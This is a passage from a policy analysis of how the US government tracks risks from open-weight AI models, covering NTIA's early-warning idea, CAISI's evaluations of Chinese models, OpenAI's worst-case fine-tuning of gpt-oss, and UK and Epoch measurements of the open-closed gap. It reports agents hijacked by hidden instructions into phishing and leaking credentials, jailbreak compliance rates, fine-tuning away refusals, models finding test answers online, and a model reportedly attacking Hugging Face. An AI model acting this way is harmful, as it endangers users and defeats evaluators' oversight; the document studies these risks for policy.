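In AGORA's copy, none of the plan's three parts contains a threshold, leading indicator or trigger for open-weight models. The plan doesn't mention risk in its section on open models, or weights in its section on the risks of frontier models. Neither section refers to the government's earlier work connecting the two subjects.

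The AI Action Plan comes closest to the NTIA's early-warning method when it explains why CAISI should test American models. Because the United States is ahead, the White House wrote, the risks in its frontier models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". The NTIA had similarly reasoned that testing the leading models would show what open-weight models would soon be able to do. But the plan's version prepares the government for a foreign adversary gaining a dangerous capability, while the NTIA's prepares it for that capability reaching anyone who can download a model, including a lone criminal inside the United States, as in the NTIA's worked example.

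The gap to measure also changed. The NTIA wanted the government to track how far open models trailed closed ones, because that lag gives policymakers time to prepare before a capability reaches open models. The White House asked for comparisons between American and adversary systems. The two measurements overlap in practice because many of the leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so a test of a Chinese model is often a test of an open-weight one. They differ when an American company publishes the weights of a very capable model. The international comparison would count that as an American success, but policymakers would have no time left to prepare for any dangerous capability in the model.

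The plan does include measures of the kind the NTIA preferred to restrictions on models. The NTIA had suggested that the best protection against a weapon might be to control its materials. The White House recommended that every institution with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it wanted this enforced rather than taking suppliers at their word. It also recommended better preparation for incidents involving AI. Either measure could reduce the harm from an open-weight model without restricting access to the weights. Neither depends on a test result, so both could be used even if no one ever sets a threshold.

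Suppose CAISI tests a closed American model and finds that it can guide someone with a master's degree through making a weapon from lightly regulated materials. Under the NTIA's grid, an official would consider restricting either the materials or that class of model. Under the Action Plan, CAISI would have the result, and the developer and the security agencies might too, but the plan doesn't specify what any of them should do about an open-weight developer six months behind.

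### What the NTIA did after 2024

The NTIA was planning to shrink its policy staff even before the White House gave it the new task. Its *FY 2026 Budget as Presented to Congress* (June 2025) proposed cutting the domestic and international policy program from 49 positions and $14.6 million in 2024 to 31 positions and $10.2 million. The pages on that program mention AI several times, in general terms and usually alongside subjects such as 5G or children's safety online. Neither those pages nor the table of contents has a line for open models.

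Congress gave the NTIA $51 million overall, more than the $47 million the agency had requested, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Law Allocating $51M for NTIA* (2026). That total doesn't show how many of the policy jobs were kept.

NTIA's public work was mostly about radio spectrum and broadband. A copy of the agency's *Newsroom* covering about January to autumn 2025 lists nothing on open-weight models. In *Remarks of Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary Adam Cassady at NVIDIA GTC*, the agency's deputy head, Adam Cassady (2025), told a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia in October 2025 that "we are the feds for spectrum, basically". But Cassady also named AI and 6G wireless networks among the agency's top priorities.

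The fullest account of the NTIA's work is *Written Statement of Arielle Roth* (Roth, 2026), the agency head's testimony to a House subcommittee on June 30, 2026. Roth reported that the NTIA had held a meeting under the Action Plan on March 10, with about 100 participants. The meeting covered the supply problems of American companies that want to build robots, a subject the White House had assigned to the NTIA in a different part of the plan. A meeting on drones was to follow. The testimony also covers satellites, emergency calls and children's screen time at school, but it does not mention open models or the meetings about them.

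Web and news searches for the NTIA together with open-weight models, small businesses and convenings found no such event. They also found no update of the 2024 report, though no search was for an update by name. A small meeting might not have been mentioned online. But Roth had nearly a year of work to report and told Congress about the robotics meeting, so leaving out a meeting on open models would have been odd. By mid-2026, the NTIA had probably carried out one of its two assignments under the plan and not started the other.

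Other agencies did more for open models. The National Science Foundation agreed to put $75 million into a project, led by the Allen Institute for AI, to build open-source models for scientific research, and Nvidia is providing another $77 million. The foundation also announced an operations center for the National AI Research Resource. The House Science Committee listed both as follow-up to the plan.

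The White House's August 2026 strategy on technology and national security names 15 critical technology areas and 12 subfields of AI and autonomy. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*, reported that its 24 pages never mention open weights. The omission may not mean much, because the White House described its lists as not comprehensive and OSTP still owed a separate plan on AI. But it fits poorly with the AI Action Plan, which had attributed "geostrategic value" to open models a year earlier.

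### CAISI's agreements, money and legal basis

CAISI inherited its access to closed models. On August 29, 2024, NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. These were the institute's first such agreements. They suited the NTIA's method because both companies were among the first to reach new capabilities and did not release the weights of their leading models. In September 2025 both companies described joint security testing with CAISI, so the cooperation had continued after the institute was renamed CAISI.

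Voluntary access works less well for models whose developers intend to publish the weights. Nobody can recall released weights, so a test can prevent a dangerous release only if it happens before publication. CAISI cannot require developers to allow testing before release.

The institute also worked with other government agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it set up in November 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The U.S. Department of Commerce did not mention the taskforce in its statement on CAISI, but it named the same three departments as partners, along with OSTP and the intelligence agencies. These partnerships matter particularly for biological and nuclear risks, where much of the expertise is outside NIST.

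CAISI had very little money for this work. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, a report on a July 2026 hearing. That is about a tenth of what OpenAI reportedly spent to train GPT-4. The $10 million was also a maximum. Federal Budget IQ quotes Congress's instruction as "up to $10,000,000", out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI. The budget stayed flat while the administration changed, CAISI got its new name and the Action Plan gave it a long list of tasks.

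The administration asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Thomas Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June 2026 presentation by two NIST officials. The presentation does not explain why its starting figure is $1 million higher than FedScoop's. The extra money would pay for tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for analysis of Chinese frontier models. While seeking this increase, the administration proposed cutting funds for NIST's laboratory programs from about $844 million to $729 million.

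Searches turned up no public figure for the size of CAISI's staff. OSTP director Michael Kratsios told the July hearing that people who can do this testing could easily earn more at private companies, and suggested bringing them into government for limited periods. The NTIA had also wanted lawyers, social scientists and policy analysts to judge the evidence, but CAISI's budget leaves little room to hire them.

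CAISI has no statute of its own. The Biden administration created the institute by executive action, and Lutnick remade it with an announcement, so another secretary could do the same. Members of Congress have tried to give it a firmer basis since at least 2024, when the House Science Committee passed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have authorized a similar center. In June 2026 the committee unanimously advanced a successor, H.R. 9363, from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would put CAISI into law with $20 million a year.

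Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year. During the committee's work on the bill, he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. At the July hearing, Obernolte argued that the work had become more urgent, citing OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face. He and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a broader bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated June 2, includes a section on CAISI.

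### Two readings of the plan

On a favorable reading, the White House kept the monitoring and gave it to an agency better able to do it. The NTIA is a small agency that mostly handles spectrum and broadband. It never proposed to run the program itself and had expected the AI Safety Institute to do much of the testing. CAISI had agreements with leading developers and worked with the departments that understand weapons. The plan kept foreign models among its tasks, called for better evaluations and made recruitment a priority. The missing threshold is easy to defend on this view, because a government with good test results can decide how to respond when it sees them. The NTIA's own grid was only an illustration, and its thresholds would not have been binding.

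A more critical reading is that the White House kept the testing but cut its connection to any decision about weights. The NTIA justified leaving open models alone by promising to monitor them and be ready to act. The White House justified it by the benefits of openness and the developer's right to choose, neither of which depends on test results. The R Street Institute likes the plan and does not make this criticism, but its description of the government's role is consistent with it. R Street says that developers must keep the right to decide how open to be and casts the government as a "facilitator" of open models, and a government in that role has no obvious use for a threshold for acting.

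The favorable reading is right that moving the technical work to CAISI was sensible, since asking spectrum experts to red-team models for biological risks would have achieved little. But it assumes that the threshold is a detail officials can fill in later. Officials may have as little as six months to make policy, so if they start discussing their options only after seeing a bad result, they may still be discussing them when the weights are released.

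The plan's text therefore better supports the critical reading. The plan comes closest to the NTIA's third policy, promoting openness, with a national security testing program added. This is better than promotion without testing, because CAISI's results could support a later policy decision. However, the plan does not say which results should prompt a review of open-weight releases or who would conduct it. Adding this would have been easy, since it requires no new laboratory or act of Congress.

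## CAISI's tests of open-weight models from 2025 to early 2026

CAISI published its first evaluation of open-weight models on September 30, 2025, a little over two months after the White House asked for such work in the AI Action Plan. By June 2026 it had published three, all about Chinese models. Of everything the government made public, these evaluations come closest to the evidence collection that the NTIA recommended. They show how capable the models were, but none tests whether a model helps people make biological weapons or what it can do once someone removes its safeguards. OpenAI ran the most thorough public test of those questions, on its own model.

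### Three evaluations

CAISI started with three models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had attracted wide attention in January 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or sets of test tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight.

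CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on November 6, 2025. The tests took place that month, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. In April 2026 CAISI tested another DeepSeek model for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

| | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report published | September 30, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | May 1, 2026 |
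| Time since release | About eight months for R1 | Five weeks | Probably a few weeks at most |
| Main American models compared | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| Benchmarks | 19 in all | 8 for capability, plus censorship | 9 for capability |
| Hijacking and jailbreaking | Yes | No | No |
| Political censorship | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adoption | Yes | Yes | No |
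| Cost | Yes | No | Yes |

CAISI's reports began to appear much sooner after a model's release. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, according to a timeline by the Tennessee State Government. Tom's Hardware pointed out that DeepSeek released another model, V3.2-Exp, the same week CAISI's earlier DeepSeek report appeared, which may have made some of the tests moot. According to the UK AISI, V4 Pro came out about five months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which puts its release in about late April 2026, shortly before CAISI's report on it. But each report covered less than the one before, and the V4 Pro report has nothing on security, censorship or adoption.

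All three reports came after the weights were public, so none could have prevented a release. Officials could still use them as a baseline for judging the next model.

How CAISI ran the models matters for that purpose because a developer's own service may add filters that a downloaded copy lacks. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally in the 2025 tests instead of using the company's service. CAISI also ran V4 Pro's weights itself, on rented cloud processors, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. NIST did not state how CAISI ran Kimi K2 Thinking, but it referred readers to the DeepSeek report for the methods.

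### How capable the models were

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark in the 2025 report. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The two models were close in science and mathematics.

CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The scores below are all percentages of tasks solved and come from NIST's page on the Kimi evaluation.

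| Benchmark | GPT-5 (closed) | gpt-oss (open, American) | Kimi K2 Thinking (open, Chinese) | DeepSeek V3.1 (open, Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting real software flaws) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking-competition problems) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
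| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

The table also allows comparisons between open-weight models, which are more useful for judging marginal risk than the gap NIST emphasized between Chinese and leading American models. DeepSeek V3.1 scored below gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, on both hacking benchmarks. Kimi K2 Thinking scored above gpt-oss on one and below it on the other. By these measures, neither Chinese model gave hackers much that they could not already get from gpt-oss.

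The V4 Pro report is the most careful of the three about measurement. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. (That figure comes from a statistical scale that combines many benchmarks.) The disagreement depends largely on which tests one uses:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%.
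- On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.
- On a set of abstract reasoning puzzles that the public cannot see, the scores were 46% and 63%.
- On CAISI's hacking problems they were 32% and 46%, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only part of the set.

Developers can train on public problems, accidentally or deliberately, so private problems are a better test of how a model handles tasks it has not seen. CAISI was now building the kind of benchmark the NTIA had wanted.

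### Security tests and whom they protect

DeepSeek's models performed poorly on security. CAISI first tested them as agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials. Ticong reported that the original R1 tried to give away two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

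CAISI also tried a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Hijacking harms whoever uses the agent, so the hijacking result should matter a great deal to a company choosing a model for its email system. The jailbreaking rate is much less informative about criminals who download the weights, because they can cheaply train the refusals away. A downloadable model that refused every malicious request at release would offer only slightly more protection than one that refused none.

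CAISI itself later acknowledged this. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), a report on another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI warned that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. It described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Censorship, adoption and cost

DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking on an expanded question set, so its results are not directly comparable. Kimi agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and it showed very little censorship in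 Spanish or Arabic.

The adoption figures are closer to the social indicators the NTIA had in mind. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. In its first four weeks, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison received in its first month. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss.

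Download counts need cleaning before anyone relies on them, for example to set a threshold for adoption. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found that CAISI's totals differed greatly from their own. CAISI had counted old models such as GPT-2, which helped put OpenAI in first place, and some popular models show unexplained jumps of 10 million or more downloads. CAISI did not set an adoption threshold for these figures.

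In 2025, CAISI found that GPT-5-mini matched the best DeepSeek model's performance at 35% lower cost on average. But in 2026, it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark.

### What CAISI did not measure in public

NIST's pages on the three evaluations give no results on whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Several benchmarks contain biology and chemistry questions, but a high score on graduate-level science does not show that a novice could make anything dangerous with the model's help. An official could not use any of CAISI's published scores to find the right cell in the NTIA's grid.

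The GLM-5.2 report of July 2026 included a biology test. CAISI recorded how often the model answered sensitive questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The test therefore measured how readily the model answers such questions more than how well it can answer them.

CAISI also did not report on models fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. In July 2026 it wrote that it had not tested any such versions for the GLM-5.2 report, and the earlier pages don't mention any. This is a serious omission for open-weight models, because an attacker would probably start by removing the safeguards.

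CAISI also did not report whether anyone had used the models for fraud, hacking or abuse, though it did report who downloaded them. Its three evaluations covered only language models, while the NTIA's firmest finding in 2024 concerned sexual images made with small image generators.

The NTIA also wanted the government to weigh the benefits of open-weight models. CAISI's cost comparisons are relevant because a cheap model is useful to a small business. But CAISI did not try to estimate what open weights contribute to research, competition or privacy.

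CAISI may have done some of this work privately, since the AI Action Plan suggested publishing only the evaluations of Chinese models. Unpublished results could help officials with access to them, but outside researchers cannot check them.

### American open-weight models

CAISI tested one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but as a reference point for the Chinese models. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes evaluations of models from DeepSeek and Z.ai but none devoted to an American open-weight model. CAISI has also tested some models without publishing evaluations of them. For example, a NIST post on cheating in AI tests shows that CAISI ran QwQ, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Cybench. CAISI may also have tested other American open-weight models without publishing evaluations.

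There is little reason to exclude American open-weight models from an assessment of marginal risk. A criminal can download gpt-oss as easily as Kimi K2 Thinking, and gpt-oss scored higher on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skill. CAISI could also persuade American developers more easily than foreign ones to share a model before publishing it.

### OpenAI's test of its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open models had studied how often the released version refused unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker would modify it. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a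 comparable model from scratch.

The researchers worked on the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs the trainer wants, to make it comply with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures with errors that another OpenAI model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking-competition problems.

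They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Tests | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology benchmarks | One point above o3 on one, below it on the others |
| Biology tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit | About level with o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
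| Professional hacking-competition problems | Little or no improvement from the training, and below o3 |
| Simulated attacks on a network | No successes without hints, for o3 either |

On one biology benchmark, the public version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. After fine-tuning, the model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. An evaluator who tested only the public version would have concluded that it had no ability in this area.

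By contrast, the original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as mismanaging its time or giving up too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

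Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss advanced the biological capabilities of open-weight models at most slightly. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss's public version. They had not fine-tuned these other models, so they probably underestimated them, which would make gpt-oss's marginal risk even smaller. But they used fairly simple tools and small training sets, so a real attacker might get more capability out of gpt-oss than they did.

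The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Of the tests described here, only this one had a threshold fixed in advance and a release that depended partly on the outcome. In that respect, it resembles the program the NTIA recommended more than anything CAISI published does.

But OpenAI itself defined High, chose the benchmarks and the comparison model, and did the fine-tuning. Its own Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Outside groups ran some tests and commented on the project, but none could delay the release, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in going ahead.

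None of this makes the measurements wrong. OpenAI had better training methods than almost any attacker, and its researchers published results that were awkward for the company, such as its model's slight lead over other open models in biology. It is less clear whether the threshold was in the right place. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a model that performed about as well as o3 may not have been far below the threshold. A government might reasonably set a lower threshold, and a wider margin of error, for a model that can't be withdrawn after release.

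Wallace and colleagues also saw a weakness in relying on marginal risk. If each open-weight release is only slightly more capable than the last, each can pass a marginal-risk test while the series moves toward dangerous levels of capability. They therefore wanted developers to consider absolute risk too. A single company can do little about this problem because it controls only its own releases, so somebody has to track the whole series, as the NTIA had wanted the government to do.

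### Competition or risk assessment

Officials presented the DeepSeek report as a contest. Commerce Secretary Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the findings would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, used the findings to argue for broader export controls. Neither proposal concerns whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models.

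The harshest criticism came from Eric Hartford, a developer who makes uncensored AI models and so has a stake in the matter. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science." He is right that CAISI reported no backdoors in DeepSeek's models, although the White House had asked it to look for them. He is wrong that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, because the comparison included gpt-oss (though not Llama or Mistral). He also objected to the private benchmarks because nobody outside CAISI can reproduce them. That is a real drawback, but the V4 Pro results show the benefit of keeping benchmarks private.

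Lambert and Brand had a narrower objection that I would be slower to dismiss.

Lambert and Brand found that CAISI had tested DeepSeek on SWE-bench Verified with a weak harness, the software through which a model works on a task, and so had scored it well below the accepted figure. NIST later noted that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. If the harness lowered the American models' scores equally, the ranking still stands. For risk assessment, however, a score that is too low understates the danger, because attackers will use the best harness they can find.

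The best evidence against political bias in CAISI's tests is that it published results that did not suit the official message. It reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American equivalent and that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on a mathematics test. It also committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it had the results. When it checked Cybench transcripts for models that had found the answers online, it found three cases involving GPT-5, one involving o3 and none involving the Chinese models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, because its V4 Pro report showed a widening gap between the two countries while an independent index showed a steady one. The two indexes were built from different tests, which could explain the disagreement without any cheating.

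CAISI therefore appears to have reported its measurements honestly, but competition with China seems to have determined what it measured. It published separate reports only on Chinese models. It tested for party propaganda in two of the three evaluations and published nothing on biological weapons in any of them. An assessment of marginal risk would have compared each new open-weight model with the best one already available, after removing the safeguards from both. CAISI had the scores for a rough version of that comparison in cybersecurity, and OpenAI had published an outline of how to do the rest.

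## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and who measures it

The NTIA wanted the government to keep measuring the policymaking runway, the time a capability takes to get from closed models to open-weight ones. In 2024 it had little more than commenters' estimates, mostly between six and 18 months. By late 2026 several groups were measuring the gap with tests, and most of their figures fell between two and eight months. The British government produced the most detailed public study of a dangerous capability, and Epoch AI, an independent research group, publishes the most regular updates. CAISI has also published a figure in months, but it compares the United States with China.

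### Subtracting the dates

The gap on a given test is the time between an open-weight model's release and the release of the earliest closed model that scored at least as well.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using an index of general ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights came out on November 4, 2026, scored 337 on that index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached the same level 64 days earlier. By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

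By December 3, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Neither model had changed, but 29 more days had passed. The 64-day figure is closer to what the NTIA meant by a runway, because the count stops when the weights are released. The 93-day figure measures how old the best open-weight model's abilities are today, and it grows daily until somebody releases a better one. People call both kinds of figure "the gap", which causes some of the disagreement between published estimates.

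Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, and noted that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. CAISI can test some closed models before their release, so American officials may learn of a capability before Raschka's count begins.

### The UK AISI study

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. The paper compares two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with earlier closed models on two kinds of test. Each Chinese model was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

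The narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. The institute used 70 of its 96 tasks, so that it could compare the results with those of older models:

- 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 for apprentices, with roughly one to three years' experience
- 19 for practitioners, with three to ten years
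- 8 for experts, with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of words a model reads and writes) per attempt.

GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at all four levels of difficulty. That is a gap of about four months, which Clark put at 4.3 months in *Import AI 465*. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. When the UK AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed one.

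The other test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. The UK AISI reported results for one called "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

On this test, GLM-5.2, from June, got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That gap of just under seven months is at the upper end of the institute's estimate of 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the best models at hacking when it came out. V4 Pro's gap on this test was therefore at least seven months, which means the headline figure slightly understates how far it trails.

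The institute treated the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also couldn't tell why a model stalled. GLM-5.2, for example, may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the longer gap as a sign that open-weight models generalize less well than their scores on short tests suggest. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, offer some support for this. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

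### Cost, and the limits of the study

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. These are the UK AISI's estimates at the developers' advertised prices:

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full run on the range | $85 | $85 | $46 | $1.19 |
| One narrow task, against GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | – | $6.12 | – |
| One narrow task, against V4 Pro | – | $12.50 | – | $0.28 |

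The figures for narrow tasks cover only the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The institute ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

A gap measured in months doesn't account for cost. An attacker could buy about 71 runs of V4 Pro for the price of one run of Opus 4.5. The extra runs help a great deal if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always fails at the same step.

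The UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, so by its account the gap had narrowed. The institute gave several reasons for caution about the newer figure. The study covered only hacking, so it supports no conclusion about other abilities. The simulated networks had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the study probably underestimated them slightly.

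That last error matters more than its size suggests, because testers who underestimate an open-weight model will match it with an older closed model and overstate the gap. Officials will then think they have more time than they do.

The method also measures only how far open models have already caught up. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before those jumps, and the institute warned that this result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. A four-month gap in June means that open models had reached the level of February's closed ones, not that they would reach April's level in August.

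### CAISI's scale

CAISI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Raw marks are not comparable when some students take an easy exam and others take a hard one, so the method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, based on which questions each student answered correctly. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

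It uses the simplest version. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are then e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference in their abilities. One number can therefore describe a model's lead across every task on the scale. In NIST's report on GLM-5.2, a model that leads by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving any given task.

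Suppose the weaker model solves a task half the time. Its odds are 1 to 1, so a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1 and succeeds 10 times in 11, or about 91% of the time. The same lead changes the success rate by different amounts on easier and harder tasks:

| Weaker model's success rate | Its odds | Odds with a 400-point lead | Success rate with that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
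| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 99% |

In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. Opus 4.6, at 999 points, should solve about 76% of them.

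The overall score weights five fields equally, from hacking to mathematics, so a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in hacking can get the same score as one with the opposite profile. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking, which is more useful for judging risk. Scores based on fewer tests are also less certain. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, they had only one benchmark of 41 tasks for its overall hacking score, so they gave that score a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

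CAISI sometimes converts its scores into a gap in months. In NIST's V4 Pro evaluation, it drew one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, and found the Chinese line about eight months behind. For GLM-5.2 it gave no gap, but it named the closed models with similar scores and the months of their release. Those dates imply a gap of about six months overall (GPT-5.2, December 2025) and about four months for hacking (Opus 4.6, February 2026). CAISI and the UK AISI's study of the gap used different hacking tests but arrived at the same closed model, which makes the four-month figure more credible.

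The eight-month figure measures the gap between countries, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI also compared the two countries and found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

### Epoch AI's cyber estimate

Epoch AI published its own estimate of the gap in hacking ability on October 16, 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, uses a cybersecurity-only version of the group's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

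*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places models' abilities and the difficulty of tests on one scale, as CAISI does, but it estimates both from each model's overall score on each benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them for the general index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On the cyber index, Mantell and Stewart report these scores:

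| Model | Weights | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March | 157 |
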